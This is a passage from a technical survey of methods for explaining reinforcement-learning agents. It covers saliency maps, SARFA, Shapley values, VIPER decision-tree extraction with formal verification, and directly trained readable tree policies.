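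The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. The researchers fixed the displayed score at one number, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to 0 every few steps, or replaced it every few steps with a random number. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. Across the alterations, the changes in saliency and reward had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent's output, but it did not show which alterations would harm its play.

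Enemies close to the player were also not consistently more salient, although observers thought they were, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

The Breakout result is less conclusive than the other two. It concerns saliency, not where the agent then sent the ball, so the agent might have learned to aim at a tunnel only in its usual place. In that case, the general claim about tunnels would be false, but a narrower claim about tunnels in that place would still hold. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their criticism applies equally to Q-learners, because the weak step is the inference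 from a bright patch on the map to a human concept such as "tunnel" or "enemy".

### Whether a map reflects the network

A map could also fail by depending too little on what the network has learned. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five methods for this problem on four DQN agents. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. That layer affects the choice of action most directly, so a faithful map should change greatly when the layer's weights are randomized.

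Maps made with the blur method changed much less than those from a similar method that covers patches in black. Huber and colleagues traced the fault to the scoring formula. Replacing the blurs with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the change in the chosen action's output made the maps depend far more on the output layer. They tested value-based agents, whose Q-values can all drop together when a blur makes the whole situation look worse. The original formula counts this uniform drop as strong saliency, just as it counts a uniform shift in a policy network's logits.

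Gradient maps show how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel, without altering the screen. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, made them for A3C agents in Breakout and Seaquest. The critic's gradients were visible around the ball in Breakout and around certain fish in Seaquest. The actor's gradients were so small that the researchers had to multiply them, by 250 in Breakout, to make them visible. Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of the image filters, highlighted the ball and the paddle for the actor, although with the colours inverted.

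The softmax function may be one cause. If the output is an action probability p, its gradient with respect to that action's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.08 when p is 0.91 but 0.001 when p is 0.999. An almost deterministic policy would therefore have a very faint gradient map even if it relied heavily on the ball. The critic's output doesn't pass through a softmax, so its gradients don't shrink in this way. Researchers have also computed gradients from units inside the network of a PPO agent for the game CoinRun.

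### Maps for one action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), which aims to count only changes that matter for the chosen action. A feature can be a chess piece or a patch of the screen. The calculation has three steps:

1. Apply the softmax function to the Q-values, which gives each action a share between 0 and 1. Hide the feature and do the same again. Call the fall in the chosen action's share Δp.
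2. Apply softmax to the other actions alone, before and after hiding the feature. Measure the difference between the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical. Set K = 1/(1 + D).
3. Combine the two numbers in a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

At the robot's junction, where the Q-values are 10, 9.5 and 2, going left has a share of 0.62. If hiding a feature lowers all three values by 2, the shares stay the same and the score is 0. If it lowers only the value of going left, from 10 to 8, the share of going left falls to 0.18 and the score is 0.61. If it raises only the value of waiting, from 2 to 9.5, the share of going left falls to 0.45. K also drops to 0.25 because the change mainly affects another action, so the score is only 0.20.

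The shares depend on the units of reward. If the robot's rewards were ten times as large, its Q-values would be 100, 95 and 20, and the share of going left would rise to 0.99, though its behavior would be the same. A policy network's logits don't have this problem, since the agent samples its actions from their softmax. Puri and colleagues describe SARFA as needing Q(s,a), but their Atari agents were the A3C agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which output only logits and V(s). SARFA's formulas also work with logits in place of Q-values. The score then measures changes in an action's probability rather than in expected reward, and it still ignores shifts that change all the logits equally.

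Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, who solved puzzles with or without a map. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead and was not trained with reinforcement learning.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
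| Fall in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

Players shown either of the two older kinds of map solved fewer puzzles than players with no map. The researchers observed that the method of Greydanus and colleagues confused people by marking pieces unrelated to the winning idea. Because a map that marks the right pieces works as a hint, the study measured how useful the maps were as hints, not whether they matched the program's calculations.

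Huber and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly on their DQN agents. They started with a fully obscured screen, uncovered the most salient pixels first, and recorded how quickly the output for the agent's original action recovered. When they obscured the screen in black, SARFA was the best method in three of the four games at finding pixels that affect the action's advantage. In Pac-Man it scored 1.70, against 0.06 for a random map. For the Q-value, which also reflects how good the state is, SARFA scored 0.83, against 3.08 for the method that covers patches of the screen in black.

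These results depended on how the researchers obscured the screen. When they used random noise instead of black, SARFA's score for the advantage in Pac-Man fell to −0.74, below the random map's −0.22. The score rose to 1.12 when they made the SARFA map by blurring instead of covering patches in black. A map therefore shows what the agent is sensitive to under one kind of damage to the screen, and may not hold for another.

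Puri and colleagues acknowledge further limits of SARFA. Because it works by removing things, it cannot show that an empty square on the chessboard matters. It also hides only one feature at a time, so it can miss a feature whose information is available elsewhere on the board.

### Explaining an action, a prediction or a result

Shapley values deal with overlapping information by hiding features in every possible combination. They come from game theory and are the basis of the SHAP values in the vasopressin study. One can imagine the features becoming known one by one, in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it becomes known:

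φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i, |C| is the size of C, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output when all features are known and the output when none are.

What the result means depends on which output v stands for. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) criticises earlier studies for applying SHAP to policies or value functions without working out what the numbers mean for an agent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, a prediction of its return, and the return it actually gets, called the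 outcome.

In one example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign gives the direction and distance to the car's destination. The car follows the sign and turns right, but the route to the left is just as short.

- **Behaviour:** The car would turn right half the time if it couldn't see the direction, so the direction contributes 0.5 to the probability of turning right. The distance contributes nothing.
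- **Outcome:** The sign at this junction contributes nothing, because both routes are equally long.
- **Prediction:** The distance on the sign helps an observer predict how far the car still has to go, although the car never uses it.

A policy doesn't specify what the agent would do with some features hidden, so the method has to assume something. A car that turns right on seeing either the direction or the distance behaves identically when the whole sign is visible, but each feature then contributes 0.25. Beechey and colleagues propose averaging the policy over all the states that match the visible features, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

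π_C(a|s) = E[ π(a|s′) | s′ matches s on the features in C ]

A small grid shows how a value estimate can mislead. The best move is north in all four squares, and the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. Without knowing the row, the prediction would be 8.5, so knowing that the agent is in the bottom row lowers it by 0.5. But the agent would go north anyway, so knowing the row changes neither its move nor its return. The opposite error occurs in tic-tac-toe. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so every position has a value of 0 and no square contributes to the prediction. Yet the agent needs to see the opponent's two marks in a row to know that it must block.

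A feature's contribution to the agent's behaviour can also differ from its contribution to the outcome. In one square of another grid, the agent's column contributed more than its row to the probability of the best action, but both contributed equally to the return, because knowing the column also made the worst action more likely.

Explaining behaviour with Shapley values requires only action probabilities, so the method works for a policy-gradient agent without a critic. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, used such values to turn DQN, PPO and A2C policies into short formulas for balancing a pole. Explaining the outcome also requires a way to run the agent with features hidden. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ combinations. The 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board already have 65,536, and an exact calculation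 over the thousands of pixels on an Atari screen is infeasible. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by training models to estimate the values across many states instead of calculating them separately for each one.

### Using the critic to explain the actor

In an actor-critic agent, the critic estimates value but plays no part in choosing actions after training. Its gradient map can be much clearer than the actor's, but it explains the value estimate rather than the agent's actions. As the four-square grid shows, that estimate can depend on information that has no effect on the policy.

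Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient to the actor were generally very different from those most salient to the critic. In Breakout, the actor came to depend on the ball and the paddle, while the critic came to depend on the top-left corner, where the agent digs its tunnel. The critic's dependence on the tunnel began suddenly, within 20 frames, and lasted for the next 70. This is evidence that the tunnel affected the predicted return, but it doesn't show that the actor was aiming at it. The actor and critic share all their layers except the last, so information about the tunnel was available to the actor, but it may not have affected the actor's logits.

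The critic's predictions can also be inaccurate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured their accuracy for PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on simulated walking and hopping robots. In training, the critic learns to match a target, its own earlier estimate plus an estimate of the advantage. On new data, it matched such targets closely, but its estimates differed from the true values by about 50 per cent. The figure may differ for Atari agents, which have different networks and rewards.

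An inaccurate critic can still be very useful in training. Agents trained without a critic earned just over a tenth as much reward as agents trained with one. The critic only has to reduce the noise in the policy updates, and Ilyas and colleagues found that it did so to some degree. A more accurate value function, which they fitted to five million steps of play, reduced the noise much further.

When someone ranks actions using the critic and a simulator, as with a DQN's overestimates, the critic's errors matter most if they change the order. The average error that Ilyas and colleagues report does not show how often that happens.

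A DQN chooses actions using its value estimates, so errors in those estimates are at least part of the reason for its choices. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's errors have no effect on what the actor does once training is over. Anyone with a simulator can also avoid those errors by taking each possible action, letting the actor play on from there, and measuring the returns.

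## Decision trees copied from agents that play Pong and balance a pole

Saliency maps and Shapley values show which inputs an agent's choice depends on, but not the rule that turns those inputs into an action. A surrogate model is a simpler model that approximates this rule. It is trained to choose the same actions as the network, in a form that a person can read or a computer can check. The best-known method for extracting one from a reinforcement-learning agent is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

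VIPER copies the agent into a decision tree. Each test compares one number, such as the height of the ball, with a threshold, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf labeled with an action. A tree's size includes both tests and leaves, so a tree with 31 nodes has 15 tests and 16 leaves. VIPER was built mainly for verification, which means proving that a policy can never do certain things. Such proofs are usually infeasible for a neural network.

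### Running the tree and asking the network

The simplest way to copy an agent is to record it playing and fit a tree to the recording. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes, which lead to situations that the trained agent never got into. The recording has no examples of how to recover from them, so the errors build up. An older algorithm, DAgger, lets the tree play and asks the trained agent what it would have done in each state the tree reaches. VIPER adds a weighting to this scheme:

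1. Play several games with the current tree. In the first round, the trained agent plays instead.
2. Label every state in those games with the trained agent's action, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), where V and Q are the trained agent's values.
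4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time, choosing the test that best separates the actions.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight is the most reward that one wrong move could lose if the trained agent took over again right afterwards. For a Q-learner, V(s) is the highest Q-value, so the weight equals the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick video clips. The new training set therefore contains many copies of states like the robot's junction, where a wrong move can lose a lot of reward, and hardly any states where all actions are about equally good.

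This makes the trees smaller. DAgger gives all disagreements equal weight, so its tree needs extra tests to reproduce choices that don't matter, such as how the paddle drifts while the ball is flying away. When such states are rare in the training set, CART is unlikely to add tests for them.

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting a copy's disagreements with the trained agent can mislead. A row of cells has a large prize just below a cell near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The trained agent walks left and then steps down. A copy that always goes left agrees with it at every step except the last and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects nearly the full reward. The paper proves that the return a copy loses is the sum, over the steps it takes, of V(s) − Q(s,a) for the action it chose, and by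 this measure the copy that always goes right is better.

VIPER's weight is a simpler version of this measure, calculated as if every mistake were the worst possible one. Like the HIGHLIGHTS score, it can therefore overrate a state because of one very bad action.

VIPER was used to copy a DQN that had the maximum score of 21 on Atari Pong. Its tree matched that score with 769 nodes, while DAgger's tree needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. A tree could match the DQN's score without choosing the same action in every state. The tree also had an easier input than the DQN, because it received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle instead of pixels.

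### Using log-probabilities as values

Labelling the states requires only the trained agent's actions, so this step is the same for a Q-learner and a policy-gradient agent. The weights are where the two families part, because a policy network has no Q-values. VIPER replaces them with the logarithms of the action probabilities:

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s)

The paper justifies this in one sentence, by reference to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an entropy bonus links log-probabilities to values. To derive the link, let τ be the strength of the bonus. In each state, the best policy maximises

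Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

To find it, define

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

p(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ )

The numbers p(a|s) are positive and add up to 1, so they form a policy. Replacing Q(s,a) with V(s) + τ log p(a|s) turns the quantity to be maximised into

V(s) − τ Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/p(a|s) )

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and p, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore p itself, and taking logarithms gives

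τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel derive a slightly more general version in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) and credit the underlying result to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. In longer tasks, Q and V are "soft" values that include future entropy bonuses. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues prove the converse in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If a policy and a state-value function satisfy this equation for every state and action, with Q(s,a) computed as the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, then the policy must be the optimal one. In a small environment with known rules, one could use this to test whether an agent's log-probabilities are values.

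The robot's junction gives one example where the condition holds and one where it doesn't. The table compares the Q-values with the log-probabilities of the soft-optimal policy for τ = 1 and of the policy with logits of 4, 1 and 1.

| | Left | Right | Wait | Gap between left and right | Gap between left and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Soft-optimal policy: probability | 0.622 | 0.377 | 0.0002 | | |
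| Soft-optimal policy: log-probability | −0.47 | −0.97 | −8.47 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Logits 4, 1, 1: probability | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 | | |
| Logits 4, 1, 1: log-probability | −0.09 | −3.09 | −3.09 | 3 | 3 |

The soft-optimal policy gives back both gaps exactly, and the other policy gives back neither.

VIPER can be used without knowing τ or V(s). If V is taken as the value of the most likely action, the weight is the gap between the highest and lowest log-probabilities, and any constant added to every action's value cancels out. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) notes that a policy gradient alone leaves such a constant undetermined. Multiplying all the weights by the same τ also doesn't change which states VIPER is likely to pick.

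The remaining conditions, that training converged and used an entropy bonus, are harder to meet. Schulman and colleagues point out that the usual bonus, as in A3C, rewards entropy only at the current step and ignores how an action affects entropy later, so the derivation above doesn't cover agents trained with it. If such an agent used a table and converged, its log-probabilities would instead reflect ordinary action values under its own slightly random policy, which would still be suitable for VIPER.

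Without an entropy bonus, gaps between log-probabilities no longer reflect gaps between action values. Nachum and colleagues note that the optimal policy then gives all its probability to one action. The log-probabilities of the other actions keep falling during training, so the gaps partly depend on how long training lasted. Suppose the policy with logits of 4, 1 and 1 at the junction also acts in a corridor where all three actions are equally good, and its probabilities there after training are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. The corridor's weight is log(0.998/0.001), or about 6.9, against 3 for the junction. VIPER would therefore sample the corridor more than twice as often as the junction, even though the choice of action in the corridor makes no difference.

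Bad weights do limited damage to the tree, because the labels are still the agent's real actions. If the weights were all equal, VIPER would be the same as DAgger, which also reached a perfect score in Pong but with a much larger tree. A good tree copied from a policy-gradient agent is therefore not evidence that the agent's log-probabilities were values.

Some policy-gradient agents don't need the substitution because their training already includes a critic that estimates Q. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) copied teams of agents trained with MADDPG, an actor-critic method, into decision trees. They took the weights from MADDPG's critic, which estimates Q from the observations and actions of the whole team. When they replaced one agent at a time with a tree at most six tests deep, the team kept at least 75 per cent of its original performance in all three environments.

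*SPOTting the Future* (2026) makes the opposite substitution. Its explanation method needs action probabilities, so for value-based agents it applies the softmax function to the Q-values. At the robot's junction, this makes going right look fairly likely, although a Q-learner that always takes the best action would never go right.

### From three nodes to almost ten thousand

Bastani and colleagues copied three policy-gradient agents. Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and the player must keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen for 250 steps. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner, and its agent sets a continuous force on each joint.

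| Task | Training method | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Policy gradient | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | Policy gradient | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | DQN | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | PPO | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The cart-pole tree has one test and two leaves. The tree sizes don't show that either policy-gradient or value-based agents are easier to copy, because the tasks differ so much. A fair comparison would require copying a Q-learner and a policy-gradient agent trained on the same task to the same score.

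The half-cheetah needs a regression tree, whose leaves contain forces instead of the names of actions. Continuous actions can also make VIPER's weight infinite. If the policy is a bell curve, the log-density falls without limit as the action moves away from the mean, so min Q(s,a) has no finite value unless the forces are restricted to a range.

A person can take in the cart-pole tree at a glance, but the half-cheetah tree has 4,878 tests and 4,879 leaves, so at least one path through it must contain 13 or more tests. An engineer could follow a single path and list the thresholds that led to a particular set of forces. That list would be a local explanation of one moment, but it wouldn't describe how the cheetah runs. It also wouldn't show what would happen if one joint were slightly more bent, because that change could lead to a distant part of the tree.

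Much of this bulk comes from testing one number at a time, which means a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. "Push right if the angle plus the angular speed is positive" is a short rule, but a tree needs many tests to imitate it. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes how many rules are needed in lists that use the same kind of test. If each of d inputs is divided into B levels, the disagreement with the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the number of rules needed for a slanted boundary grows at least in proportion to B^(d−1). With ten levels, that is on the order of 1,000 rules for four inputs and 100,000 for six. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes VIPER as limited to tasks with few inputs and poorly suited to continuous control.

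Researchers can limit the tree's size instead. *DiPRL* (2026), which uses VIPER as a baseline for PPO agents, allows at most six tests on a path. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) allow at most three tests, and therefore eight leaves, so that a person can work through the whole tree by hand.

However, a strict cap on the tree's size can make it a poor copy. On a 12-by-12 grid with holes in the ice, VIPER's capped tree scored 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best possible. A tree of the same size that Vos and Verwer optimised directly for reward scored 0.68. VIPER had used some of its few leaves on a part of the grid that the trained policy often visited but the tree never reached. VIPER's weights make this error possible because they are based on Q-values, which are calculated as if the trained policy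 will make all the later moves, and a small tree can't reproduce those moves.

### What the proofs cover

In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. The tree takes the same action in every state that leads to a given leaf, so within that region of states the ball and paddle move according to linear formulas. With these formulas, they used Z3, a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions, to search for a starting state in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would not return to the upper half within 40 steps. If no such state exists, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses.

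Z3 found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had played perfectly in test games, but these covered only a sample of the possible starts. The researchers found that the tree took a clearly bad action in one region and added a test at the top of the tree to correct it. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also solved the problem. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. Each check took less than five seconds.

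The cart-pole proof is weaker, showing only that the pole stays close to upright for the first ten steps, starting from nearly upright positions and using a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, which means that the cart and pole settle at the target position. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, because the reward required only that the pole stay up. They obtained a provably stable tree by copying a controller from conventional control engineering instead of the network.

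The researchers had no formulas for how Atari Pong behaves, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. Instead, they measured robustness, the largest change to the seven inputs that is guaranteed not to change the tree's action. The calculation took under three seconds for each of five states. For a policy-gradient network with the same inputs, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

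A decision tree that is too large for a person to read can still be easy for a computer to verify. The 769-node Pong tree would take hours to study, but a computer can go through every leaf in seconds.

### Other ways to extract a policy

Saulières reports that a successor to VIPER, which divides the states among several trees, matches the original agent more closely than VIPER does and earns more reward. Milani and colleagues found the difference in performance too small to justify the more complicated policy. Other researchers have changed the kind of model used for the copy, or the information needed from the agent to make it.

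*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) replaces the tree with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient for each action and converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function. VIPER has to query the trained agent repeatedly for labels, but the paper's method, EXPLAIN, works from a fixed set of recorded games. Training aims both to raise the probability of actions with a high advantage and to keep the copy's probabilities close to the original agent's. On a balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of them equivalent, combining the two aims gave higher and steadier returns than imitation alone. On a second task, imitation alone was enough.

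They also copied an agent that traded a financial asset. A chart of each input's importance to the agent had shown that most of them mattered, which didn't reveal a strategy. The linear copy amounted to a simple rule of buying when the quantity that traders are offering to buy at the best price exceeds the quantity on offer for sale, and betting on a fall when it is smaller. In a simulation without trading costs, the copy's profits were satisfactory compared with the original's.

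All the agents in these experiments were value-based, and EXPLAIN needs their Q-values to calculate advantages. For a policy-gradient agent, EXPLAIN would need a critic, a simulator or the log-probability formula. The formula's unknown τ would matter here because it changes the balance between the two aims.

The method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) used only recorded states and actions, so it worked for both a DQN that drives through a road junction and agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. The user first supplies a vocabulary of facts, such as "a requested shelf is one cell to the north". A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions. One rule was that a warehouse robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf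 is at most one cell to the north.

The rules are easy to read, but in the warehouse they accounted for just under 30 per cent of the agents' actions at the end of training. They did better for loading a shelf than for moving and turning, probably because a robot can reach the same place by many routes. Even the 30 per cent is lenient, because it counts how often the rules allow the action the agent took, with no penalty when they also allow others.

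Garrido-Merchán also extracts logical rules from PPO agents and turns them into a Prolog program. One task, in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door, has only 16,944 reachable states, so the method can record the agent's most likely action in every one and compute its advantages exactly from the rules of the task. Summing the advantages over the states where the program and the agent disagree, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, gives a guaranteed limit on the return lost by copying. This limit was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the standard worst-case limit.

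The method then edits the rules and keeps every change that increases the return. In all 15 runs with agents whose training had been cut short, the edited program outperformed the agent. This helps someone who wants a good policy, but each improvement makes the program a less accurate description of the original agent.

### What a copy reveals about the network

A tree that almost always agrees with the network is a good summary of its behaviour in the states where the two were compared, and it can expose a fault immediately. When *ReShap* (2026) distilled agents for several games into trees, two trees copied from A2C agents, for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, had a single leaf because each agent had taken the same action in every recorded state. Such a tree shows that the agent's choice didn't vary with what was on the screen in those states, but it doesn't show what went wrong in training.

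A high score is weaker evidence than agreement with the network's actions, because two policies can earn the same reward in different ways. VIPER makes such differences more likely by giving little weight to states where a different action would not reduce the reward. The three-node tree shows that one test is enough to balance the pole, but the network may combine all its inputs and earn the same score.

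Copies of the same agents can also lead to conflicting explanations. In one of the games that Milani and colleagues studied, two defenders had to cover two targets. When the researchers fitted a tree to each defender separately, both trees relied mostly on the position of the target that the attacker was trying to find. When they fitted the trees jointly, each tree focused on a different target. All the trees were copied from the same trained networks, so the copying method caused the difference.

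The terms a copy uses also affect how well it works on new grids. Garrido-Merchán found that a PPO agent's performance on an 8-by-8 grid could be reproduced with either nine logical rules about objects or decision trees based on cell coordinates. On 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, the rules still scored 0.947 and 0.988, while the trees scored zero. Tests on the original grid could not have revealed this difference.

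A decision tree copied from a network doesn't describe the computation inside it. The Pong tree takes the ball's position and speed as input, so it doesn't show how the DQN finds the ball among the pixels. The tree also has no input for the opponent's paddle. Its perfect score shows that a player can win without that information, but the DQN may still use it.

The proofs have the same limitation. The losing case that Z3 found in toy Pong did not occur with the original network, and a network could also have a fault that its tree lacks. A proof about the tree therefore protects users only if the tree is deployed instead of the network. The tree's faithfulness to the network then no longer matters, because the tree is the policy, and a small tree can be read directly.

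## Decision trees and other readable policies trained directly

Researchers can train a readable policy directly on rewards instead of training a network and then replacing it with a readable copy. Policy gradient has some advantages over Q-learning here, although the usual claim about explainability would suggest the opposite. The policy has to store only what to do in each state, and the value estimates that help train it can stay in a separate critic that nobody needs to read.

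### Soft trees

Gradient methods improve a policy through many small changes to its numbers. They can't easily train a decision tree, because a small change to a threshold usually alters no decision at all. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, used soft trees instead, in which each test sends a state down both branches in different proportions. If the test compares an input s with a threshold c, the share that takes the "greater than" branch is

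μ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − c)))

where k sets how sharply the share changes near the threshold. The tree's output is the average of its leaves, weighted by these shares. The leaves hold action values in Q-learning and action probabilities in policy gradient.

Silva and colleagues compared Q-learning and policy gradient as ways to train a decision tree, using a game on a row of four squares. The game ends at square 1 or square 4, and each move from square 2 or 3 earns one point. The best policy goes right from square 2 and left from square 3, so the tree needs one test with a threshold between 2 and 3, ideally 2.5. They set the rest of the tree to its ideal values and calculated how each method would update the threshold. Under Q-learning, the update is zero at five thresholds, only one of which is 2.5. Under policy gradient, it is zero at a single threshold, which is 2.465 if play starts in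 square 2 and 2.535 if it starts in square 3. Either threshold gives the best policy.

A simplified calculation shows how Q-learning can go wrong. With γ at 0.95, the better move is worth 20 and the worse one is worth 1 because it ends the game. Squares 1 and 2 belong to the same leaf, which predicts 20 for going right. That is correct for square 2 but not for square 1, the end square, where no reward remains. The paper's sample episodes include a last step in square 1, and if Q-learning makes an update there, it can reduce the error only by moving the threshold. If the threshold is 1.2 and k is 10, the agent wrongly goes left from square 2, and the error in square 1 pushes the threshold down nearly 300 times as hard as the error in square 2 pushes it up. Policy gradient multiplies each push by the reward still to come, which is zero in square 1, so the last step has no effect.

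Many Q-learners make no update in end states, which in this calculation removes the push in the wrong direction, so the example is weak evidence against Q-learning in general. It still illustrates a wider problem with small trees, which can't store accurate values for every state. Q-learning may use the tree's few tests to reduce errors that don't affect the choice of action.

In their larger experiments, Silva and colleagues trained every agent with PPO, so the results compare trees with networks, not policy gradient with Q-learning. The table gives average total rewards.

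| Task | Network | Soft tree | Crisp tree | Tree fitted to recorded play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The soft trees did at least as well as the networks, but in Lunar Lander the network was a weak baseline. The best network there had no hidden layers, and Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) later reached 241 on that task with a PPO network in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. The trees in the last column are also a weak baseline, because they learned from recordings alone, without VIPER's repeated corrections.

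A soft tree is hard to read because each test can combine all the inputs and every leaf contributes to the output. To make it crisp, Silva and colleagues kept only the most heavily weighted input in each test and the most likely action in each leaf. For example, a test of whether 0.6 × angle + 0.5 × speed is above zero becomes a test of whether the angle is above zero. At an angle of −0.1 and a speed of 1, the original test passes because the sum is 0.44, but the crisp test fails. The conversion barely lowered the score in cart-pole but lowered it by 186 points in Lunar Lander.

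The crisp wildfire tree never sends a drone south or east. This works because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest, and anyone reading the tree can see that it would not suit a fire moving the other way.

Fifteen people then worked out by hand what three cart-pole policies would do in five states each. They finished significantly faster with the crisp tree and a crisp list of rules than with a simplified network, and rated both significantly more usable and interpretable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The study measured how easily people can calculate single actions on a very simple task, not whether they understood the policy's strategy.

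### Crisp trees with a neural critic

Later methods avoid the conversion by training a crisp tree throughout. Vos and Verwer, whose 2024 method pairs a tree actor with a neural critic, never calculate a gradient through the tree itself:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Play 10,000 steps and use the critic to estimate the advantage of each action taken.
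3. For every state visited, calculate the action probabilities that a policy-gradient step would produce.
4. Fit a new tree to these probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Update the critic and repeat, 1,500 times in all. Every tenth round, test a version of the tree that always takes each leaf's likeliest action. At the end, return the best of these versions.

Each new tree has to learn the whole policy from the latest batch of play, so the batches must be large. The researchers limited trees to 16 leaves and compared them with VIPER's trees and both kinds of network.

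| Task | DQN | Tree copied from DQN | PPO network | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 306 | 367 | 493 | 494 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −149 | −628 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Navigation in 3D | 0 | 0 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results are averages over only three training runs. Except in Pendulum, directly trained trees do well on the tasks where policy-gradient networks do well, and trees copied from a DQN do well where Q-learning does. Neither family produces better small trees on every task.

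How large a tree must be also depends on the task. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal performance on cart-pole, but a harder version, in which the pole starts hanging down, required between 64 and 128. Even a tree too large to take in at once can be partly readable. In one tree for the harder version, the rules for a cart far to the left mirrored those for a cart far to the right, although training did not require this.

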